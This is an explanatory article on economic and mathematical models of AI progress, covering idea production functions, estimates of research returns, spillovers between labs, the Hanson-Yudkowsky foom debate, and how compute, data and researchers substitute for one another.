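# Models of AI progress at the level of the research community

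## Systems, labs and research fields as units for modelling AI progress

A model of AI progress describes, usually mathematically, how fast artificial intelligence systems improve and why. Such models differ in the unit they represent. Some represent individual AI systems by their scores. Others represent how one laboratory turns computing power and researchers' time into better systems, or treat the whole field as one laboratory. A community model represents many laboratories, universities and open projects separately, along with the ideas, people and resources that move between them. The choice of unit matters because one lab working alone and many labs building on each other's results can produce the same rate of progress, but progress would be affected very differently in the two cases if the leading lab closed or everybody stopped publishing.

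### Basic terms

Developers train a modern AI system by running a learning algorithm over a large body of data. The algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until the system performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs behind progress in the most capable systems: computing power (compute), algorithms, and data. Researchers compare finished systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule.

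The frontier is the best performance any actor has reached on a given measure. If three labs score 71, 64 and 60 on a programming test, the frontier is 71, and a fourth lab that scores 73 raises it to 73. The frontier depends heavily on the choice of measure. An algorithm may perform far better on the world's largest cluster than on an ordinary home computer, which is why Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural.

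Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given performance with less compute. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a common reference point for measuring it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better methods cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

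Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. A lab with 10 units of compute and methods four times as efficient as a reference year's has 40 units of effective compute, as much as a lab with 40 units and the old methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites estimates that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and the efficiency of methods 2.83-fold. Together, those rates would raise effective compute almost twelvefold a year.

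A spillover occurs when one actor's research benefits from another actor's work. For example, if lab A publishes a way to keep large training runs from failing, and lab B reads it and saves three months, B has benefited from a spillover. Diffusion is the spread of a method or capability through the field, and the diffusion lag is the time between the first actor reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. If A reaches some benchmark score in January and B reaches it in September, the lag is eight months. The lag alone does not show that a spillover occurred, since B may have reached the score without help from A's work.

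### Four kinds of account

A snapshot, usually a leaderboard, measures AI systems at one date. Its variables are systems, tasks and scores, and it can show which system does best on each task at that date. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020), which reports on a Stanford workshop of over 150 experts, observes that comparisons on public datasets have both measured technical progress and driven it. It also notes that work on a single dataset can produce methods that fit little else, and that researchers drop easy datasets for harder ones, which makes it hard to assemble a long series of comparable snapshots.

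A fitted trend adds time as a variable. It relates one or more measured quantities to the date and can be used to project their future values if they keep growing as they have. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing about fivefold a year, which would mean roughly 3,000 times more compute by 2030. It also estimated that the length of software tasks that AI systems complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling about every seven months.

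Trend models can be more elaborate than a line fitted to data points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines estimates of each model's capability with its training compute and release date. It first estimates how much capability rises with compute among models that share a training recipe, then attributes the remaining differences in capability to the quality of the algorithms. With compute held fixed, algorithmic progress adds around 0.3 units of capability a year on the paper's own scale.

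A trend does not identify its own cause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that compute, and not the passage of time, explains most of the measured gain in efficiency. Compute budgets have grown so steadily over time that a fit against compute looks much like a fit against time. If compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving at the old rate under the time-based explanation, but most of the measured improvement would stop under the compute-based one.

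A single-lab model explains progress by one developer's inputs and choices rather than by the date, so it can be used to estimate how progress would change if that developer chose differently. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In the paper's scenario, half goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. With an example value from the paper, four times the compute for capability research doubles its speed, so a lab that cut that share from 50 percent to 12.5 percent would, at that moment, progress half as fast. The model can also represent a delay during which compute keeps growing. If compute doubles while the lab waits, the lab can later follow its original path with half the original share.

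Models of an entire field also belong here when they treat the field as a single unit. Cunningham and colleagues use a single stock of methods to which all research adds. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) relate the field's yearly output to total computing resources and the number of people in relevant occupations. They found that papers and patents double about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. They account for the gap by giving compute a weight of only 0.2, which they took from payroll statistics instead of fitting it to the data. The model explains 88 percent of the variation in papers and 93 percent in patents.

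That is a fairly good fit for a model without separate labs, and it is evidence against the claim that describing long-run progress requires tracking every actor. The fit is weaker for performance. The model explains 73 percent of the variation in the study's index of benchmark results, which doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the number of papers did. A model with a single stock also assumes that every discovery is available to everyone at once, or at least that the degree of sharing never changes, so it cannot be used to study the effects of a change in sharing.

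A community model represents the methods and resources of each actor and the links between actors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) links several labs through a prize they compete for and a risk of catastrophe they share. It compares how much compute labs devote to research when they race with the amount that would maximise their joint profit. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) links labs by the transfer of improvements. The model starts with one loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. It then joins many such loops, with a number for how strongly a gain at each lab raises later research at each other lab. In these equations, the joined labs can amplify a small gain over successive development cycles even when the gain would fade inside any one of them. Burtsev offers the accompanying scenarios as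 demonstrations, not forecasts.

However, linking ten labs in Burtsev's way requires a hundred such numbers, ten for the labs' effects on themselves and ninety for their effects on each other. Outsiders can observe very few of them.

### Two fields with the same best score

A hypothetical example shows how links between labs can affect progress. Two fields have three labs each, and every lab currently scores 50 on the same benchmark. In each round, lab A finds an improvement worth 4 points, lab B one worth 3 and lab C one worth 2. The improvements are all different, and their gains add up when combined. In the first field, every lab publishes its improvement immediately, so each lab gains 9 points a round. In the second field, each lab keeps its improvement to itself, so lab A gains 4 points a round, lab B gains 3 and lab C gains 2.

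| Round | Publishing field: every lab | Secretive field: lab A | Secretive field: lab B | Secretive field: lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 59 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| 2 | 68 | 58 | 56 | 54 |
| 3 | 77 | 62 | 59 | 56 |

Both fields have the same table of scores today. Three rounds later, their frontiers are 15 points apart, although their labs are equally talented and have done the same amount of research.

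A fitted trend would soon reveal the difference in this example, but only because the example holds research effort fixed. Suppose secrecy brings lab A more investment, since it no longer gives its advantage away, and A now finds 9 points a round by itself. The best score in the secretive field then runs 59, 68, 77, exactly as in the publishing field, so a trend through the best scores cannot separate the two. A full leaderboard would offer a hint, since the three labs would score 77, 59 and 56 in the secretive field and 77 each in the publishing field. But three equal scores can also come from labs that each made the same discoveries alone.

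If lab A closes after the third round, labs B and C in the publishing field continue from 77 and reach 82 a round later. In the secretive field, the best remaining lab is B, which goes from 59 to 62. Forecasting this difference requires knowing which labs had access to which improvements, and best scores don't include that information.

The size of the effect depends on the assumption that the labs find different things. If B and C only rediscover parts of what A has found, publication adds nothing to the frontier, which then moves 4 points a round in both fields. The case for a community model therefore depends on overlap, secrecy and incentives, which have to be measured.

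### Where the idea came from

The disagreement over units dates back to at least late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the blog posts from the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

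Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and shares nothing until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s and planned to use such tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. The next day he listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap is narrower when information leaks or competitors share standards, and wider when earlier wins make later ones easier or quality depends on a few crucial design choices.

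Yudkowsky answered that gains would stay local. AI programs of the time differed so much in design that nobody could buy learned content and plug it into a new system; it was easier to redo the learning. Improvements in code would face the same barrier, because a program can change its own source far more easily than it can sell the change to a program built on other principles. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then settle on standards, after which groups that share improvements beat loners who start from scratch. "But the real sticking point seems to be locality," he wrote on 7 December. He found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead if AI improves mainly by accumulating content within a common architecture. One project might do so if AI improves through many deep architectural insights in quick succession, but he saw no sign of this in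 AI research. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he still disputed that a small project in a basement could become powerful enough to take over the world in something like a weekend.

One of Yudkowsky's premises has held up poorly. Most language models now share a basic architecture, the transformer, and anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and build on them, which is very nearly the off-the-shelf content he said did not exist. His conclusion could still be right, because labs keep many of their best methods private and an AI able to redesign itself might depend less on outside content than any present system does. Hanson and Yudkowsky were in effect arguing about the size of spillovers between projects, and neither had measurements of it.

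In 2015, Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, called for dynamic, quantitative models of AI progress. He considered existing work on evaluating AI static because it compared systems with a benchmark but did not represent how the field had reached its present state or where it might go. He wanted the models to include hardware as an explicit variable, partly because faster machines make a given algorithm perform better and let researchers run more experiments to find new algorithms. He also wanted them to include human input, both as the hand-tuning a system needs to do well (the less it needs, the greater the progress) and as the research effort behind new methods, perhaps in research years adjusted for quality. Because advances in one subfield can help another, as machine learning helps language processing, he wanted the models to link subfields, and he pointed to a model of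 human intelligence in which separate abilities strengthen one another.

Brundage sketched these ingredients without equations and mostly treated researchers as a single group searching for better algorithms. Few people followed up at first. Five years later, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, still described modelling AI progress as a goal that "has seen few efforts", most of them simple extrapolations.

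### The parts of a community model

Hanson's leaks and standards and Brundage's inputs together supply most of the components of a community model. Such a model starts with a set of actors, each with its own methods, staff and compute, and a rule (the idea production function) for how research effort and existing knowledge turn into better methods. It also needs to represent the resources that actors share or compete for, such as chips, data and software, and the benchmarks on which they try to set records. Rivalry affects how much each lab spends on research and how fast it moves. Disclosure determines which results leave the lab, and diffusion determines how long others take to absorb them. Researchers also have to divide their effort among approaches, some crowded and some nearly empty. The last component is the set of links through which one actor's gain raises another's later productivity.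 Burtsev includes observing competitors, scientific exchange, reused software, a common labour market, shared infrastructure and, at times, access to the same AI models.

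## How research effort across the field turns into better methods

Economists had an equation for how research produces better methods long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones published the standard form of this idea production function in 1995. He wanted to describe whole economies, in which the number of researchers and the productivity of workers both grow by a few percent a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI as follows:

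dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of AI methods, which most studies measure by efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same performance. R is the research input at a given moment, such as the number of researchers, and dA/dt is how fast methods improve. The constant δ only sets the units. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) describe two ways research becomes less productive, and together they determine the returns to research, r.

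### From researchers to returns

If research never became less productive (λ = 1 and β = 0), a fixed number of researchers would improve methods by the same percentage every year, and doubling the number of researchers would double that percentage.

A value of λ below 1 accounts for the loss from working in parallel. Two teams that start at the same time may try the same thing, and the field gains nothing from making the same discovery twice. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress. Secrecy probably lowers λ, since labs that cannot see each other's results will repeat more of them. An estimate of λ from a period when most labs published could therefore be too high for a period when most do not.

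A β above 0 means that ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ × R^λ ÷ A^β. If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve methods half as fast in percentage terms once those methods are four times as good.

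For A to grow at a constant rate, research input has to grow just fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

Under steady growth, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If a field's research input doubles every year and its efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.5.

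r is fairly easy to estimate because it doesn't require knowing λ and β separately. However, two fields with the same r can respond differently to a sudden change in the number of researchers. If λ and β are both 1 in one field and both 0.5 in another, each field has an r of 1, but quadrupling the researchers overnight would quadruple the speed of progress in the first and only double it in the second.

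### What changes if AI does the research

While people do the research, R depends mostly on hiring. If AI systems did all of it, R would also depend on A, because more efficient methods let the same chips run more AI researchers. With hardware fixed and R proportional to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up as methods improve if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

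In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought (2025) describes a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. After the next doubling, it can run four. Whether progress speeds up depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

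| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers at work | If the papers needed triple each time | If they double | If they rise by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| Long-run r | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.7 |

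In the last column, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the toy model reaches infinite progress after eight months. Forethought does not take this literally, because it expects r to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits. It does not know how far away those limits are.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. If efficiency were doubling every month when AI took over the research, an r of 0.7 would make each doubling take about 35 percent longer than the last, but AI software would still improve roughly thirtyfold within the first year. These calculations treat all AI researchers as one pool, so they leave out how a gain at one lab might speed up research at others.

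### Estimates from papers and from one company's inputs

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI estimated r in two ways. In one, they used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research input and compared its growth with existing estimates of efficiency growth. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Their estimate for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, was also above 1. They had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

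Their other estimate used the staff and compute of one company, OpenAI, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They expressed growth as continuous yearly rates, where 0.69 means doubling in a year. OpenAI's staff grew at 0.85 (2.3-fold a year) and its compute spending at 1.3 (3.7-fold). The efficiency of training language models grew at about 1.1 (threefold).

Combining staff and compute into one research input requires a compute elasticity, which is the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1 percent. In a competitive market, this should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59 percent. A more careful count put it at about 75 percent, and Ho and Whitfill used the midpoint, 0.67. The steady-growth formula then gives:

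Growth of research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

So for language models, r is 1.89 when papers measure research input and just under 1 when OpenAI's staff and compute do.

Both figures apply when all research inputs grow together. If AI did the research on fixed hardware, only the labour would grow, and 1 percent more labour would raise research input by 0.33 percent. Ho and Whitfill therefore multiplied r by 0.33 to correct for limited compute, which brings every central estimate below 1.

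| Field and measure of research input | r if all inputs grow | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.42 (0.24 to 0.69) |
| Language models, papers | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.62 (0.35 to 1.06) |
| Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The exact compute share hardly affects the uncorrected OpenAI estimate, which is 0.99 with a share of 59 percent and 0.93 with 75 percent. It matters more after the correction, when the same two shares give 0.40 and 0.23.

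The correction assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that the two were good substitutes in one version of their model and strong complements in another. Forethought made a smaller correction. It started with estimates for several kinds of software, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and allowed for improvements that efficiency measures miss, such as new capabilities. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 with hardware fixed. It made the smaller cut partly because better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, and partly because small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth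 of the compute.

Estimates of efficiency growth are at least as uncertain as estimates of research input. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold growth would raise the OpenAI estimate of r from 0.96 to 2.0. With compute held fixed, the estimate would be 0.66.

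But Ho also argued that the usual model overstates the contribution of research effort. Some methods save more compute the larger the training run, so part of the measured efficiency gain comes from using known methods in larger runs. Tadepalli cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for the rest, or a growth rate of only 0.09 a year. Dividing 0.09 by the 1.15 for OpenAI's inputs gives an r below 0.1, although the two figures cover different periods.

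Tadepalli's own estimate falls between these extremes. He takes a weighted average of four measures of efficiency growth, with half the weight on the decline in the amount of compute needed to run models, and gets 0.92. Dividing this by staff growth of 0.86 at the leading labs gives 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so the true value could be above or below 1. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar view in a note on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which two METR researchers had helped write. METR considers the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the feedback loop, and does not rule out a substantial acceleration.

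### Research that the counts leave out

All these estimates require a choice about whose research to count. The transformer architecture uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. The idea owes much to computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research behind better language models. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out the academic research that OpenAI used.

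Such omissions affect r because parts of the field grow at different speeds. Ho and Whitfill expected that staff and compute had grown more slowly in academia than at AI companies. If so, including academics would lower the growth rate of research input, and the same gain in efficiency would imply a higher r.

Suppose a lab's research staff grows from 100 to 400 over two years, while the outside community whose work it can read grows from 250 to 300. In that time, the lab's methods become eight times as efficient, which is three doublings. In the table, w is the value to the lab of one outside researcher relative to one of its own, so research input equals the lab's staff plus w times the outside community.

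| Value of an outside researcher (w) | Research input at the start | Research input after two years | Doublings of input | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 460 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 350 | 700 | 1 | 3 |

The lab and its progress are the same in every row, but r doubles between the top row and the bottom one.

According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by about 23 percent a year, while OpenAI's staff more than doubled each year. Dividing his efficiency growth of 0.92 by the sector's continuous growth rate of 0.21 gives an r of about 4.4 instead of 1.07. That estimate is probably far too high because it counts everyone in the sector as equally useful to the leading labs.

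Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that outside ideas may be of little use to those labs, because an innovation that works in a small model can fail in a very large one. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Academics can rarely afford the experiments that would show which innovations still work at large scale. If labs have to run most of those experiments themselves, w is close to 0 and counting only one lab's inputs is nearly right.

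This is a reasonable objection to counting every outside researcher equally, but it does not show that spillovers are small. A lab might ignore thousands of papers and still gain a lot from one, as the spread of residual connections suggests. Measuring w would require tracing where the methods in large systems came from and how much each contributed. Ho and Whitfill did not even have figures for how much compute academics had used over time.

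Outside research can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's earlier article *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway progress when some of the gains come from software progress elsewhere. Suppose the lab in the invented example took one of its three doublings of efficiency from outside. Its own research input doubled twice and produced the other two, so the return on its own research is 1, not 1.5.

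The right correction to r depends on what outsiders contribute. If they are in effect additional researchers working on the same problems as the lab, their work belongs in the research input, and including it raises r. If they supply gains that the lab could not have made by adding staff, those gains should not count as returns on the lab's research, and removing them lowers r. In that case, a lab that automated its own research would still depend on outsiders for part of its progress. A community model can include both kinds of contribution, but it needs data that a single-lab estimate can do without only because it ignores outside research.

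### Limits of the equation

Even with perfect data, the equation might not apply to automated AI research, because Jones designed it for economies whose inputs grow slowly. Automation could multiply AI research input by orders of magnitude within a few years, which is faster than the growth behind any historical estimate of r.

In the equation, more researchers can also make up for less skilled ones. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all. Runaway progress then requires AI both to become efficient fast enough at the tasks it can do and to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. He calculates a separate return for each requirement, and both have to exceed 1.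 His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the spread to new tasks, but both returns exceed 1 in only 49 percent of his simulations. He does not present that figure as a probability.

Another difficulty is that the exponent λ reduces the benefit of adding researchers in parallel but sets no limit on it. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 times as many researchers would speed up progress a hundredfold, and adding more would always help. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Ho said that OpenAI could not push the rate of algorithmic progress arbitrarily high even by running a trillion copies of GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

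In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives two reasons for a ceiling on the gains from parallel research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once without making any one of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research input is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them. If a lab's tools can support 1,000 researchers, hiring 9,000 more achieves nothing until the tools improve.

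In this model, an r below 1 still rules out runaway progress, but whether an r above 1 produces it also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If that technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, an r above 1 leads to runaway progress as usual. If it improves more slowly than research input grows but faster than AI methods improve, progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot make it rise indefinitely.

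Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to use them. His objection therefore applies less to estimates of r for the past than to using those estimates to forecast a world with millions of AI researchers. He also expects automation to help in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, such as better judgement about which experiments to run (called "research taste" in the AI Futures Model).

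AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling substantially, but perhaps only once. But copies of one model also tend to share its biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. By the same reasoning, several labs with differently trained models could make better use of a given number of AI researchers than one lab running identical copies, provided the labs share results.

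Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by experiment. Researchers would give increasingly large teams of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. The researchers would record the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. The experiment could distinguish the loss caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which data on steady growth cannot do.

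## Compute, data and software that researchers share or compete for

The research input in the idea production function combines what economists call rival and nonrival resources. A chip is rival because nobody else can use it while one lab runs an experiment on it, whereas a published dataset is nonrival because a hundred labs can train on it at once without using it up.

### How each kind of resource enters a community model

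Chips, experiment time and skilled staff are rival resources, meaning that one lab's use of them leaves less for other users. In a community model, the labs' shares of each rival resource must therefore add up to the total supply at any moment. Published datasets, software libraries and open weights are nonrival, so the model needs no such constraint for them and includes the full amount in the equation for every lab with access.

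Suppose ten labs have 100 chips each, and one of them writes a library that makes experiments run 25 percent faster. The field gains the equivalent of 25 chips if the lab keeps the library to itself, and 250 if it publishes it. In a field of a hundred such labs, publishing it would add the equivalent of 2,500 chips for the same programming work.

Owners can withhold a resource even when many people could use it at once. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) argues that firms may hoard data because they fear competitors would use it to displace them. A model of the research community therefore has to record which datasets exist and who can use each one.

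The limit on chips is looser than the adding-up rule suggests, because supply grows and much of it lies outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That year, the world's stock tripled and OpenAI's compute quadrupled. If two labs that together held 20 percent of the stock kept growing at OpenAI's rate, and the stock kept tripling each year, they would hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Soon after that, their growth would be limited to that of chip production.

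Until then, labs compete for chips mostly through prices. The hourly cost of using GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. Anthropic also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, a direct competitor. A model with fixed shares of compute could not represent such deals.

Access to chips helps labs recruit researchers, so a lab that loses chips may lose researchers too. When Meta recruited top researchers in 2025, it offered them very large pay packages and promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Candidates for university posts also ask about computing facilities before they accept, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *The Best AI Researcher in the World Isn't Coming to Your Campus* (2026).

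Shared datasets have contributed a lot to public research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year. They trained small models with these combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better datasets cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Most of the datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, Common Crawl, so different groups kept finding better ways to use one shared source. Patel and Han warn that this cannot continue indefinitely, because the collection is finite.

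Open weights have also become a common research input. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models, accepted by eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. In these papers, researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most often. A university group that starts from Llama avoids the cost of training a large model from scratch but still needs chips to modify and test Llama.

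### Compute behind the methods in large models

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much computing went into methods that developers later used in large models. Barnett chose the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail, and listed 36 methods from these models and their predecessors. All 36 concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Where the original paper for a method gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations (individual calculations) in all its reported experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

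| Method | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware speed, in trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common word pieces | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Provides the basic design of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory needed for training across many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation in transformers | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

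The two measures can differ greatly. A quarter of the methods required almost no operations, often because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But researchers needed many chips to test whether the new arrangement ran well on a large cluster.

Among the other methods, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew 2.14-fold. Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the growth came from higher spending as well as cheaper chips.

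Barnett then asked whether researchers could have developed each method under a limit on compute. About half of the methods needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU, could provide. The original transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight much older GPUs. But if the trends continue to 2028, a typical new method will need about 1,000 H100s.

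These figures leave out failed and unpublished experiments, which can use most of a lab's research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent only 9.6 percent of its 2024 research and development compute budget on the final training of released models. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6 and 12.3 percent over slightly later periods. The companies spent the rest on experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Published papers can also understate the compute behind successful work. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors about the number of GPUs they had used. Of the 140 papers that also stated a number, 65 stated fewer GPUs than their authors reported in the survey.

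On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett's catalogue is therefore fairly good evidence that small groups could have developed many of these methods, but weaker evidence that they could have shown the methods to work in the largest models.

### Whether more researchers can make up for less compute

A group with few chips might compensate by hiring more researchers or choosing its experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. At zero, a lab needs them in fixed proportions.

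Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research input F, where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute:

F = (γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

To see what σ does, suppose γ is one half and a lab gets 1,000 times as many researchers but no more compute:

| σ | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330-fold |
| 1 | About 32-fold |
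| 0.5 | About twofold |
| 0 | None |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could not do more than double the research input.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected data on staff numbers, wages, the rental price of compute and the compute used to train each lab's models, and looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

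Their other specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate then falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The two answers differ because computation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls by 90 percent and the largest training runs become 100 times larger, an experiment one-tenth the size of the largest run costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, labs devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If the input is raw compute, that share grew as the price fell, which is consistent with compute being a good substitute for labor. If the input is large experiments,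 labs spent relatively more on them even though their price had risen faster than wages, which suggests that labor could not easily replace them.

Neither result is secure. The estimate of 2.58 falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, with a different measure of compute prices. The large-experiment estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but it depends heavily on the assumption that research compute was one third of training compute for every lab and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they based that ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

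Denain and Wu estimate a very different split for OpenAI that year, with about nine times as much spending on other research and development as on final training runs. An error in the fixed ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the factor by which it was wrong changed over time, because the method compares changes within each lab. The fixed ratio also implies that the number of large experiments at each lab never changed, even though the second specification is supposed to measure the effect of that number.

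In a community model, the choice between the two specifications determines how much a talented group with few chips can contribute. In an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more than 400 AI researchers were asked what limited their choice of projects, and more of them named talent than compute. This fits the first specification better, but most researchers do not work on the largest models.

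### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

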